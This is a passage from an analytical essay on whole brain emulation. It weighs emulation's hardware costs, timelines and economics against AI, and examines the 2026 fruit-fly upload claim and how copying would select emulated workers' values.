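If memory is the main expense, that also undermines Hanson's idea that emulations could retire cheaply by slowing down, because a slow emulation needs as many petabytes as a fast one. A retired emulation would have to move to cheaper, slower storage, which might be fast enough because it would read its synapses less often.

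### How long until the price falls?

Cost would have to halve five or six times to close a 40-fold gap, and nearly eight times to close a 200-fold gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computing power a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general.

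Memory has improved much more slowly, and memory is what emulations need most. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the amount of memory per dollar rose by 9.0% a year across all of NVIDIA's datacentre chips and by 5.8% a year for the most powerful ones. The choice of trend makes an enormous difference:

| What gets cheaper | Source | Doubling time | Years to close a 40-fold gap | Years to close a 200-fold gap |
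|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI chips since 2023 | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 9 | 13 |
| Computing, graphics chips, older data | Epoch AI | 2.5 years | 13 | 19 |
| Memory, all datacentre chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 8 years | 43 | 61 |
| Memory, top datacentre chips | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 12 years | 65 | 94 |

The memory rows are probably too pessimistic. They divide the price of a whole chip by its memory, so they include the price of processing power that an emulation would mostly leave unused. In the central case, 15,000 of the 20,000 chips are needed only for their memory. A purpose-built machine would have more memory for each processor. But even if that extra memory were free, the 5,000 chips that do the processing would cost \$10,000 an hour, still 50 times the professional's rate. At Epoch's current trend, closing that gap would take nearly ten years. Based on hardware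 costs alone, emulations therefore seem unlikely to match human wages within a decade, and they could take several decades.

Rental prices have recently risen rather than fallen. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from \$1.70 an hour in October 2025 to \$2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing rents up 35% in 2026 for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200. Memory is also scarce, and the research firm TrendForce expects the shortage to last through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

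This shortage exists because AI companies want the same chips. Even if it ends, they would still want those chips in a world with emulations. Anyone who wanted to run an emulation would have to outbid a company that could use those 20,000 chips to run more than a thousand AI workers.

For the same reason, cheaper hardware doesn't help emulations catch up with AI, and AI is also getting cheaper in other ways. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At the slower rate, AI becomes 125 times cheaper in three years. Hardware improving at Epoch's rate makes an emulation 3.3 times cheaper over the same period, so it becomes about 38 times more expensive relative to AI. Benchmarks are easier than most jobs, and a fall that steep can't continue for long. But once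 AI can do professional work, the price of that work will drop below \$200 an hour, and an emulation will have to match that lower price to compete.

### Could a smaller network hold the same person?

Better software would also have to reduce the computation that emulations need. The memo cites Joe Carlsmith's central estimate from 2020 that $10^{15}$ operations a second would match the computation the brain does for thinking, which is up to a thousand times less than the detailed simulation needs. Perhaps engineers could "distil" an emulation by training a smaller neural network to respond as it does.

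The emulation would have to be compressed drastically to fit in memory. To match the price of a \$200-an-hour professional at human speed, the network has to fit on 100 chips, which hold 8 terabytes, or less than half a bit for each synapse in the brain. The memo puts the information needed to specify a synapse at around 100 bits, so more than 99% of the description of the woman's wiring would have to go. She might not need it, since much of the brain deals with balance, breathing and sight, and a lot of the rest may be redundant. But nobody knows whether her sense of humour or her memories of her sister would survive.

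The method would work best if the brain divides neatly into regions. Engineers could then run the full emulation, record every signal entering and leaving a region, and train a small network to replace that region. If they could observe only what the emulation says and does, they would learn far less from each hour and have to run the emulation for much longer. The author guesses that a distilled network could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could reproduce how that person's beliefs and memories would develop over months or years. Training on one subjective year would cost \$350 million at human speed. It would also put somebody through a year of life to produce training data, which raises moral concerns.

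Engineers could at least compare the compressed emulation with the full one, which they couldn't do with a model trained on a diary. They could start both versions from the same moment, give them the same week of experience and look for differences. Since two runs of the same brain would also diverge, they would need many runs to distinguish a change of character from ordinary variation. A change that takes a subjective year to appear would take months to detect, even at a few times human speed.

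Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposes first training neural networks on data from many brains to learn how each region works, then scanning only the regions that distinguish one person from another. This could save a great deal of scanning, but the rest of the emulation would be based on other people's brains, so its success depends on how much of a personality is confined to a few regions.

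Even a well-compressed emulation would probably lose to AI at ordinary work. Evolution had to build the brain from cells and chemistry, and a faithful copy would keep most of the resulting inefficiencies, whereas AI developers can use any method that works. The author concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete. That is a strong claim about all future technology, and it would fail if AI stalled at about human level for decades, but there is no obvious reason for AI to stall there.

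### Work that needs a human

So emulations need work that an AI can't be allowed to do and that living humans, who are available for \$200 an hour, can't do either. The work has to require one particular person to be in several places at once, or require something that nobody can do to a living brain.

People most often propose using emulations to supervise AI. The memo objects that emulations would be too slow and too expensive, that the scan kills the volunteer, and that small errors in the update rules might produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane". Ordinary drugs and minor genetic differences already change how people think and feel. The memo also predicts that developers will know more about the motives of their AI systems than about an emulation's, since they can inspect an AI's internal states and will have put far more effort into designing and testing it.

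The last objection is the weakest. Developers have little need for an emulated supervisor if they can tell what their AI's goals are, but if they can't, AI supervisors are no substitute for one, however cheap. Cost also isn't decisive when only a few supervisors are needed. Twenty emulations would cost \$7 billion a year, and a thousand one-hour tests of one emulation's honesty would cost \$40 million. A government might reasonably pay that before it released a superintelligent AI. But it could hire twenty living people it trusted for about \$8 million a year. For the extra billions, it would get supervisors who were modestly faster and were certain to share the same character, but who would also share the same blind spots.

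The most ambitious use of an emulation is to enhance it step by step into a superintelligence that keeps human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a finished emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", although the emulated person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. But the memo argues that if drugs can alter a personality, making somebody much cleverer could alter it far more, and that the effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose structure its developers chose. Everyone else would also have to stop improving AI during the enhancement, which would probably take a worldwide moratorium.

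The price makes this even harder. Testing 1,000 variants of an emulation for a subjective year each at human speed would cost \$350 billion, use half the world's AI chips and take a calendar year. At 1,000 times human speed, it would take nine hours. A moratorium would lower the cost, because AI companies would need fewer chips, and it might allow time for several rounds of testing. Still, testing edited copies is the one proposed use of emulations that living people couldn't perform more cheaply, since nobody can copy a living brain, edit the copies and go back to the original if they turn out badly. Anyone who expects a long moratorium should take this use more seriously than the memo does.

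Researchers could also study an emulation as a reference for human values while they designed an AI. The author doubts that they would learn much, because language models have already absorbed an enormous amount of human moral reasoning, researchers can interview people without killing them to scan their brains, and one emulation may not represent humanity. The best counterargument is that books and surveys record what people think now, whereas an emulation could tell us what it thought after a century of reflection. But at five times human speed, that would take twenty years, and an emulation whose update rules were slightly wrong might reach conclusions the original person never would. It also isn't clear that a lack of information about human values is the main problem, since an AI could describe them perfectly and still not act on them.

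### Hanson's economy with AI workers

Much of Hanson's economics still applies if AI does the work instead of emulations, because it doesn't depend on workers having human brains. An economist's lecture posted on the blog survival8 (2026) describes AI agents running on millions of chips and working as remote colleagues. There could be billions of virtual research assistants, each thinking perhaps 100 times faster than a person. They would design better chips and robots. In the lecturer's models, growth would explode once AI had automated both mental and physical work.

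Growth like Hanson's would require automating almost all work, including manual jobs such as plumbing. Emulations would meet that condition more easily than AI. An emulation can do any mental work that the original could, so copies could take over nearly every office job at once. AI may be very good at some tasks but useless at others. If a tenth of the work still requires people, and nothing can be finished without it, output can rise at most tenfold, however many copies of the AI there are.

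Hanson's growth forecast doesn't rely on emulation alone, because past growth rates don't indicate what kind of worker would cause the next jump. In the later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a roughly decade-long transition to faster growth some time in the next few centuries. He hasn't abandoned emulations, though, and was still giving talks on *The Age of Em* in 2026.

The wage argument becomes simpler. An ordinary AI system has no equivalent of $m$, the least that an emulated lawyer would be willing to live on, so the price of its work can fall to

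$$w = h + r,$$

the cost of running its hardware and repaying the loan that bought it. No one has to find volunteers, and reluctant ones can't slow the process down. Hanson's argument that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery also loses its point, since there are no wages to withhold.

Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), an interview with the economist Anton Korinek, raises the question of what happens when income that once went to labour goes to capital. Hanson's emulations would spend much of their pay on hardware, so hardware owners would already do well. With AI, those owners and the developers would receive all the income. This makes redistribution easier to defend, because a tax on AI labour would fall mainly on its owners, while a tax on emulations would take money from poor workers.

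Hanson's account of clans applies only partly to AI. A handful of AI models could do most of the world's work, just as copies of a few hundred people would in his scenario, and employers would know each model well from long experience. But a model's developer, rather than its copies, would do the borrowing and bargaining that Hanson assigns to clans. The developer could also keep prices up more easily than a clan could, because it can decide how many copies to run without asking them. Competition from other developers would be the main limit on its prices.

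The idea of short-lived copies applies very well to AI, because a company can start an AI for one task and stop it afterwards without persuading anyone to accept deletion. The details that Hanson derived from human psychology, such as hour-long tasks and retirement, don't carry over, since nobody can predict the habits of AI workers by asking what people would do in their place.

The most important loss is that AI workers with no property would not share our interest in laws that protect savings, whereas retired emulations would. The humans who own the AI would still want their property protected, but that helps only as long as the AI obeys them. Hanson's advice to own shares before wages fall applies at least as strongly if the new workers are AI, but one of his main reasons for thinking the shares would be safe no longer holds.

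## Whether emulation or AI will come first

Hanson's 2016 book describes a future in which emulations do the jobs, because he expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Many of his readers already thought that AI would come first, and ten years later they have better reasons to think so.

### How Hanson dated AI

When Hanson met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5–10% of the way, according to Alexander's Slate Star Codex review. If that pace held, getting all the way to human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson guessed that emulation would take about a century. In that time AI would advance another 25–50% of the way, which roughly fits his assumption that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulation arrived.

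Alexander thought Hanson held the two technologies to different standards. AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, but Hanson set aside large published surveys of them in favour of his own conversations. His estimate of a century for emulation came from a few articles by enthusiastic futurists, and as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists.

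Alexander also doubted that the pace would stay steady, since a bigger economy would put more money and better technology into AI research. Hanson replied that extra funding produces much less than proportionate progress, but Alexander found that the study Hanson cited for this was about government spending on crop research. Even with steep diminishing returns, the estimate might not hold. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, as in some of Hanson's own examples, then 300 times as much effort makes progress about 17 times as fast, which shortens 400 years to 23.

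Alexander also argued from history. Engineers built cars without imitating muscle, aircraft without flapping wings and power stations without the chemistry of living cells. Each time, they had a working machine long before anyone could copy the biological one. In 2016, AI could beat chess grandmasters while emulation researchers were still struggling to make an emulated worm wriggle. These precedents are suggestive, but none of those engineers could scan a muscle and reproduce it part by part, so we can't infer much from them about what happens when copying becomes possible.

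AI's record since then strongly supports Alexander's view. By late 2026, AI systems can converse on almost any subject, write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, although they still need supervision in many jobs and robots remain poor at most manual work. Hanson's method failed to predict this because it treated progress in each subfield as separate, when one technique, training very large neural networks on large amounts of data, advanced many subfields together.

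There is no agreed scale for judging whether AI is now halfway. It probably is if halfway means doing half the kinds of intellectual task that people do, but probably not if it means doing half of all paid work without human help. But Hanson's premise requires AI to stay below halfway until emulations arrive, which even an optimistic estimate puts more than twenty years from now.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. The 2026 memo gives five to ten years as the most likely range, while Erdil and Besiroglu gave thirty years in 2025.

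Much of this disagreement is about whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI. People who think they are can extend recent trends and get a date within a decade, but those who think AGI needs another discovery, such as a way for AI to keep learning on the job as people do, have no trend to extend. Forecasts also vary because people define AGI differently, and an AI that can do a programmer's job may arrive years before one that can do nearly all intellectual work. Even if AGI arrives late, emulation won't necessarily come first, because it could take even longer.

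### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping fields. These researchers need to record living brains, map dead ones and build models from the results. The table shows how far they have got, with some details from Schons's essay for Asimov Press.

| Animal | Neurons | Recordings of single neurons | Wiring map | Best models |
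|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About half the neurons, for minutes | About ten complete maps | Basic crawling and sensing |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete maps, male and female | Every brain neuron, much simplified |
| Zebrafish larva | Under a million | About 80% of the brain | Several whole-brain scans, tracing unfinished | Separate circuits, such as eye control |
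| Mouse | 70 million | About a million neurons | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | 1 mm³, or about a millionth of the brain | Full neuron count, guessed wiring |

Recording is the hardest of these to scale up. To record many neurons at once, researchers usually engineer them to glow when active and film them through a microscope, a method called calcium imaging. The films typically have only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Electrodes are fast enough but usually reach only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

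Schons estimates that a complete recording would sample each neuron 200 times a second. For a mouse, that means 14 billion measurements a second. The best mouse recordings film a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements and falls short by a factor of 700. For a human brain, the factor would be 860,000. More microscopes won't easily close the gap, because most neurons in a large brain are too deep for light to reach. Electrodes are an alternative, but they damage the tissue they pass through.

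The outlook is better for wiring maps, because dead tissue doesn't move and researchers can take as long as they like. But a map may be of little use by itself. Biologists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. Randi and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Zanichelli and colleagues describe, stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

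Other researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model based on the worm's wiring, can sense its surroundings and crawl in a realistic zigzag, but it can't learn.

People who doubt emulation often ask why anyone should expect a human emulation when researchers can't emulate a worm. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body takes. In some respects, a larger animal that holds still is easier. This explains why recordings of the worm are so poor, but the worm still shows how much a map of a nervous system leaves out.

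The zebrafish larva may currently be the most promising animal. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same larva's brain with an electron microscope. With both kinds of data from one animal, they can check what they can infer about each neuron's behaviour from its structure. The project has cost more than \$10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the wiring map to be finished in 2026.

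At the other end of the scale, the 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons has about as many neurons as a human brain but resembles it in little else. Researchers at Fudan University extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and was a useful test of the computers.

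### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, next to a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, said the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* quotes a co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, calling it "a copy of a biological brain". Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. If these claims were right, the usual forecasts for emulation would be far too late.

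Eon had joined two existing pieces of software. One was a 2024 brain model by Shiu and colleagues (Philip Shiu is also an author of the 2025 survey). It includes every neuron in the fly brain but gives them all the same electrical properties, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is simply

$$w_{ij} = g\,A_{ij}$$

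where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between them, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and $g$ is one constant for the whole brain, which Shiu's team set by trial and error. Even so, the model predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. That is impressive for a model with so little in it besides wiring.

The other piece was NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that came with controllers for walking and grooming. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a LessWrong post, explains how the two worked together. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, Eon's program activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and ran the model for 15 milliseconds. It then read a few hand-picked output neurons and translated their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". The controllers moved the legs, the fly's surroundings changed, and the cycle repeated.

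A short script could have given the same commands, with one rule for dust, another for sugar and walking as the default. The video would have looked much the same. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, but Eon's model included none of them. The flickering display came largely from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which Eon called "somewhat decorative".

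Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the same objection more strongly. It argues that a random signal, or a model of another animal's brain, could produce convincing fly behaviour through such a body. The foundation, which promotes emulation research, wants tests that compare activity inside the model with activity inside a real fly. For example, a fly has a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, so an emulated fly should have one that works the same way. Another useful test would be whether scrambling the wiring makes the virtual fly behave any worse.

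Andregg responded that uploading comes in levels. But then Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as was almost any other model that uses real wiring. Eon's technical blog post was much more careful than its announcement and admitted most of these limits. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advised the company, said he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

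A better map, covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord, came out later in the year. It has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, so modellers can now include the cells that Eon left out. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run the full loop from senses to movement. The one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber works on only one song and makes little use of what the fly sees. In other projects, most of the behaviour came from a flexible controller that the builders had trained on top of the wiring.

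Nobody has emulated a fly yet, and experts disagree about how long it will take. Schons thinks a well-validated model of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. According to the LessWrong post, many fly researchers had considered an uploaded fly decades away. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as an emulation, since Schons expects a generic model built from many animals' data, whereas the post's standard is a copy of a particular fly that would respond to anything as the original would have.

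### Why the update rules are hardest

A fly is also easier to model with fixed connections than a human or other mammal. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

Modeling a brain gets harder as the period the model has to cover gets longer. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, through physics that researchers have tested for decades. Over the next few seconds, its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken. Over minutes to hours, they change more lastingly, and over days to weeks, some disappear and new ones form. Scientists understand the slower processes less well, and these processes depend on more complicated chemistry, including which genes are active and which proteins the cell makes.

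Small errors in the slow processes may also matter more. The 2026 memo notes that people can lose large pieces of brain to injury or surgery and still think and talk. But changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. If the rules for these slow processes were slightly wrong, an emulated person might seem normal on the first day and then gradually change, as someone might after years on an unsuitable drug.

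To find the rules, researchers need to know how a neuron of a given type and state changes over a given time after particular inputs. They could grow human neurons in a dish, stimulate them, wait, then preserve the cells and measure the molecules inside. The measurement destroys the cell, so each experiment gives only one before-and-after comparison, and neurons take one to three months to mature. According to the memo's estimates, a million measurements would cost about \$100 million and a hundred million would cost \$5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a living brain.

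Researchers could instead simulate the chemistry of individual synapses, but each measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. They may only have to solve most of this problem once, though, because people may differ mainly in their wiring and share most of their update rules. The second emulation would then be much cheaper than the first.

### Dates and prices

In his Asimov Press essay, Schons assumes that researchers first succeed with a small brain, for about \$100 million. He then expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about \$1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could come ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later, which would put the human one between the late 2060s and the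 late 2090s.

The price of wiring maps shows why the range is so wide. Mapping the first worm cost about \$16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about \$100 per neuron, so the price halved about every five years over roughly forty years. Mouse neurons are much larger, and checking the computer's tracing of one by hand costs about \$1,000. To map a whole brain for \$1 billion, the full price per neuron would have to be about \$10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. If costs kept halving every five years, reaching the mouse target would take more than thirty years and the human one more than eighty.

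But progress has recently come in jumps. A Google program called PATHFINDER reduces human checking by a factor of about 80. If that saving held for whole mouse brains, checking would cost about \$12.50 per neuron, which is close to the mouse target but doesn't include the cost of the microscopes. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse map would need \$7–21 billion of human checking and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and \$100 million, helped by expansion microscopy and by protein barcodes that give each neuron its own colour.

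Prices would have to fall another thousandfold for a human map. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about \$100 billion with equipment at today's prices. That is more than the tens of billions he allows for the whole emulation, so his date assumes that scanning gets considerably cheaper.

Earlier forecasters used quite different methods:

| Forecast | How the forecaster reached it | First human emulation |
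|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Technological trends, given enough funding | Before mid-century |
| Sandberg, 2014 | 100,000 random scenarios for computing, scanning and neuroscience | Median of 2064 |
| Hanson, 2016 | Judgement, citing futurists | In about a century |
| Asimov Press, 2026 | Expert conversations and cost trends | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |

Sandberg's model is now mainly of historical interest, because he built it before PATHFINDER and before the first complete map of an adult fly. Even so, eighteen years of better microscopes have hardly brought the expected date closer. Schons's optimistic date is about the same as the 2008 roadmap's, and adding the shorter of his two delays, 20 years, puts emulation slightly later than Sandberg's median.

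Schons is also forecasting something less useful than Hanson's workers. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of any one person. Skills, like memories, depend on what a person has learned, so an emulation without any one person's memories might also lack anyone's skills. The memo's author, who basically accepts Schons's dates, adds that they seem to be for a brain whose connections don't change. Hanson's economy requires emulations that copy particular skilled people, can learn, and are available at a price employers will pay. Those would presumably come later.

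A forecaster can turn these considerations into a rough probability that emulation will come first. Suppose she gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within twenty years, a 20% chance of taking twenty to forty and a 10% chance of taking longer, and thinks emulation has almost no chance of coming first in the first case, a 20% chance in the second and a 60% chance in the third. Her overall probability is then 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, but more than half of the total comes from the case where AGI takes over forty years. An unexpectedly long delay to AI would therefore raise emulation's chances more than better microscopes would.

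### Emulation as a limit on AI timelines

Emulation can still affect forecasts of AI even if it comes second. Suppose every attempt to design an intelligent machine from scratch fails. Someone could still get human-level intelligence into a computer by copying a brain, without a new theory of how intelligence works. If $T_A$ is the date of AGI and $T_E$ the date of the first human emulation, then software reaches human ability at

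$$T = \min(T_A, T_E) \le T_E$$

So anyone who accepts Sandberg's median should think there is at least a 50% chance of some kind of human-level software by 2064. AGI itself could come later, but probably not much later, since emulated researchers would keep working on it.

The possibility of emulation matters a great deal to people who think AI is very hard. In 2016 Hanson thought AI might need centuries, but he expected machine workers in about a century because of emulation. It matters much less to people who expect AGI by the mid-2030s, because an upper limit in the 2060s barely changes their forecasts.

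The limit is also only as reliable as the estimated date of emulation, $T_E$. If there is no level of detail at which a brain model can safely ignore finer details, emulation may never happen. If emulation is possible but the first human emulation arrives in 2098, near the end of Schons's range, the limit excludes hardly any AI forecast that people now take seriously.

The two dates are probably also connected. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2064 and emulation has a 50% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 90%. But a war, a collapse in research funding or an end to falling computer prices would delay both. If emulation arrived by 2064 only in futures where AGI had already arrived, the chance would stay at 80%. The true figure is presumably between 80% and 90%, so for most forecasters the possibility of emulation makes human-level software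 by a given date slightly more likely. It makes it much more likely only for those who, like Hanson in 2016, expect AI to arrive very late.

### How soon would emulation follow AGI?

If AGI comes first, it could design experiments, write the simulation software and trace neurons faster than any human team. Schons is sceptical about how much AI can speed up the work, because emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which consist of waiting for chemical processes to finish. The memo's author accepts these physical limits but thinks that with advanced AI they add up to about a year instead of decades.

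The memo's plan for scanning a human brain in one year divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Technicians or robots would soak each block in gel, expand it, stain it and image it, which takes four to five days, mostly waiting. The scan would need about 16,000 fast microscopes, or about 64,000 to finish in three months. Nobody yet makes such microscopes at the required resolution, and manufacturers produce only a few hundred comparable instruments a year.

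Before that, researchers would have to grow neurons, work out the update rules and try the whole process on mice. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they later found they had missed an important protein, they couldn't go back and measure it. The memo's estimate for the total is about six months if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends roughly \$10 billion on equipment. Its more realistic estimate is over twelve months, and longer still if a cautious team wants to test the process on monkeys first.

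The author doubts that even a superintelligent AI could find a much quicker way to scan. A scan must capture details about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Brain scanners that leave a person alive cannot resolve anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre, and the sharper optical methods reach only about a millimetre deep. The author admits not having thought very hard about exotic alternatives such as nanotechnology.

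A year seems more convincing as a minimum than as a forecast. It leaves little time to find out whether the emulated person stays sane. Even at five times human speed, the top of the memo's range, checking five subjective years of her life would take another calendar year. Any serious problem would mean correcting the rules and starting again. Two or three years therefore seems more likely than one, even with excellent AI. During that time the AI would keep improving, unless somebody stopped it.

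### If AI development stopped

A long halt to AI is the most plausible way for emulation to come first. The length needed depends on when the halt began. If governments stopped AI at today's level and emulation proceeded on Schons's optimistic schedule, it would need to last more than twenty years. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a one in three chance of lasting 22 years, falling to about one in ten if the yearly chance of collapse were 10%.

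If the halt began only after AI could run most of the laboratory work, the wait might be two or three years. A halt with a 5% annual risk of collapse would have at least an 85% chance of lasting that long. The memo's author thinks this is the best case for emulation. However, governments would have to let AI become extremely capable and then stop just before it became too dangerous, and everyone would have to agree roughly where that point was.

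The terms of a halt could also hold back emulation. Researchers need AI to trace neurons and to estimate what they can't measure. They would also need tens of thousands of AI chips to run a single emulation, so an agreement that barred anyone from assembling that many would stop emulations along with AGI unless it made an exception. With an exception, governments would have to inspect the exempt computers to make sure they were running an emulation.

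## What emulated workers would value

If a halt to AI lasted long enough for emulations to come first, much would depend on what the emulated workers valued. Hanson argued in 1994 that these workers, though copies of people, would not have the values of ordinary people, because lenders and employers would copy a few people millions of times and would not copy most people at all.

Values can already evolve this way among biological humans, but slowly. Hanson's example is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If every child kept the religion and had as many children, Hutterites would eventually outnumber everyone else. But a century is only about four generations, and children often reject their parents' values. A copy of an emulated adult needs no upbringing and starts with exactly the original's values.

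### How copying selects values

In the economy Hanson describes, wages fall until hardly any emulations will agree to be copied again. Those who still agree will work for the lowest wages and value life even when it is hard.

Suppose 10,000 people have become emulations and only one of them is willing to be copied at the going wage. Her clan, meaning she and her copies, doubles every month, as fast as the economy in Hanson's scenario, while the other 9,999 make no copies. After ten months the clan has 1,024 members, or 9% of the population. It makes up 62% after fourteen months and 99% after twenty.

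That is an extreme contrast between one willing person and thousands of unwilling ones. More generally, let $p_0$ be the willing type's starting share of the population, and let $R$ be its monthly growth factor divided by everybody else's. After $t$ months its share $p_t$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,R^t$$

In the example, $R$ is 2. If the willing clan instead grew 10% faster than the rest each month, it would still be only about a thousandth of the population after two years. Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two, so slight differences in willingness would have little time to change the population's makeup through copying alone.

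Investors could make it happen much faster. They want borrowers who will repay, so Hanson expects them to look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". If a lender interviewed all 10,000 emulations and backed only the ten most willing, all new copies would be of those ten from the start. If the same ten instead had a 10% monthly advantage, they and their copies would take six years to make up half the population.

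Hanson also mentions cruder methods. Someone could drug or torture an emulation, see whether she became more willing, and start again from the same saved copy if she didn't. He does not advocate this, and suspects nobody would need to do it because people's values already vary so much.

### Why the winners would not be the poorest

Hanson concludes that, because copies cost money, the values that succeed over many rounds of copying are those that earn a lineage the highest long-term return on everything it spends, whether on new copies, new skills or leisure. These are not necessarily the values of people who love being copied and don't mind being destitute.

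Suppose two clans each start with \$1 million. The first values company so much that it makes copies even though each one earns back only 90 cents for every dollar spent on her. The second makes a copy only if she will earn back \$1.10 per dollar. The first clan may have more members for a while, but after ten rounds it has about \$350,000 left and the second has \$2.6 million, so the second can afford seven times as many copies. A clan unwilling to make any copies would also fall behind, because it would pass up profitable investments.

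Hanson expects emulations to keep any holiday that raises their output by more than it costs, and to give up pleasures that don't. He therefore does not expect them to become as poor as possible.

Selection would also favour emulated workers who are relaxed about losing one copy but very careful about ruining their clan. Suppose a copy costs \$1,000 and has a 10% chance of earning \$20,000. She brings in \$2,000 on average, but nine times out of ten she runs out of money and loses her hardware. Many people would refuse this gamble because they think of that loss as dying. People who think of it as losing some recent memories would accept, and their clans would grow richer. But a clan that staked its entire fortune on such a gamble every month would soon be bankrupt.

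### Work, death and other minds

In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld lists many further predictions, some from Hanson's 2016 book and some his own. The predictions about work and death are the strongest because they follow directly from who gets copied.

Emulations would care a lot about work. An employer typically creates a copy, or a whole team, for a particular job and ends or retires them when it is finished, so their jobs are, in Hanson's phrase, "literally their reason for existing". Oesterheld suggests that they might therefore need ethical causes less to give their lives meaning. An emulation would also know that her original had considered the job and agreed to it, which should make her less likely than a human child to resent being created. Resentment is still possible, and Oesterheld notes that Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* opens with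 a copy who feels it.

An emulation who refuses to make short-lived copies would lose a lot of work to those who agree to. The emulations who prosper would therefore probably still want at least one copy of themselves to survive, but would mind much less about losing any particular copy. This inference is strong if short-lived copies save as much money as Hanson thinks. Oesterheld also suggests that emulations might come to see the clan as what matters morally, much as many people care more about saving a species than about its individual animals. That is more speculative, because many soldiers are willing to die for their country without thinking that only countries matter.

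Emulations would probably also take the interests of other software minds more seriously than we do, since they would be software themselves. This could matter a great deal if most future minds run on computers. The inference is good for minds similar to theirs but weaker for AIs, because people have often mistreated groups who differed from them far less than an emulation differs from an AI.

### Animals, suffering and authority

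Other predictions, based on how emulations would live, are weaker. Emulations would have no reason to farm animals for food or test drugs on them. People tend to adjust their beliefs to excuse what they already do, so Oesterheld expects that emulations, with nothing to excuse, would care about animals more than we do. This motive for callousness is real and would disappear, but that alone would not make emulations care about animals, and most might never meet one.

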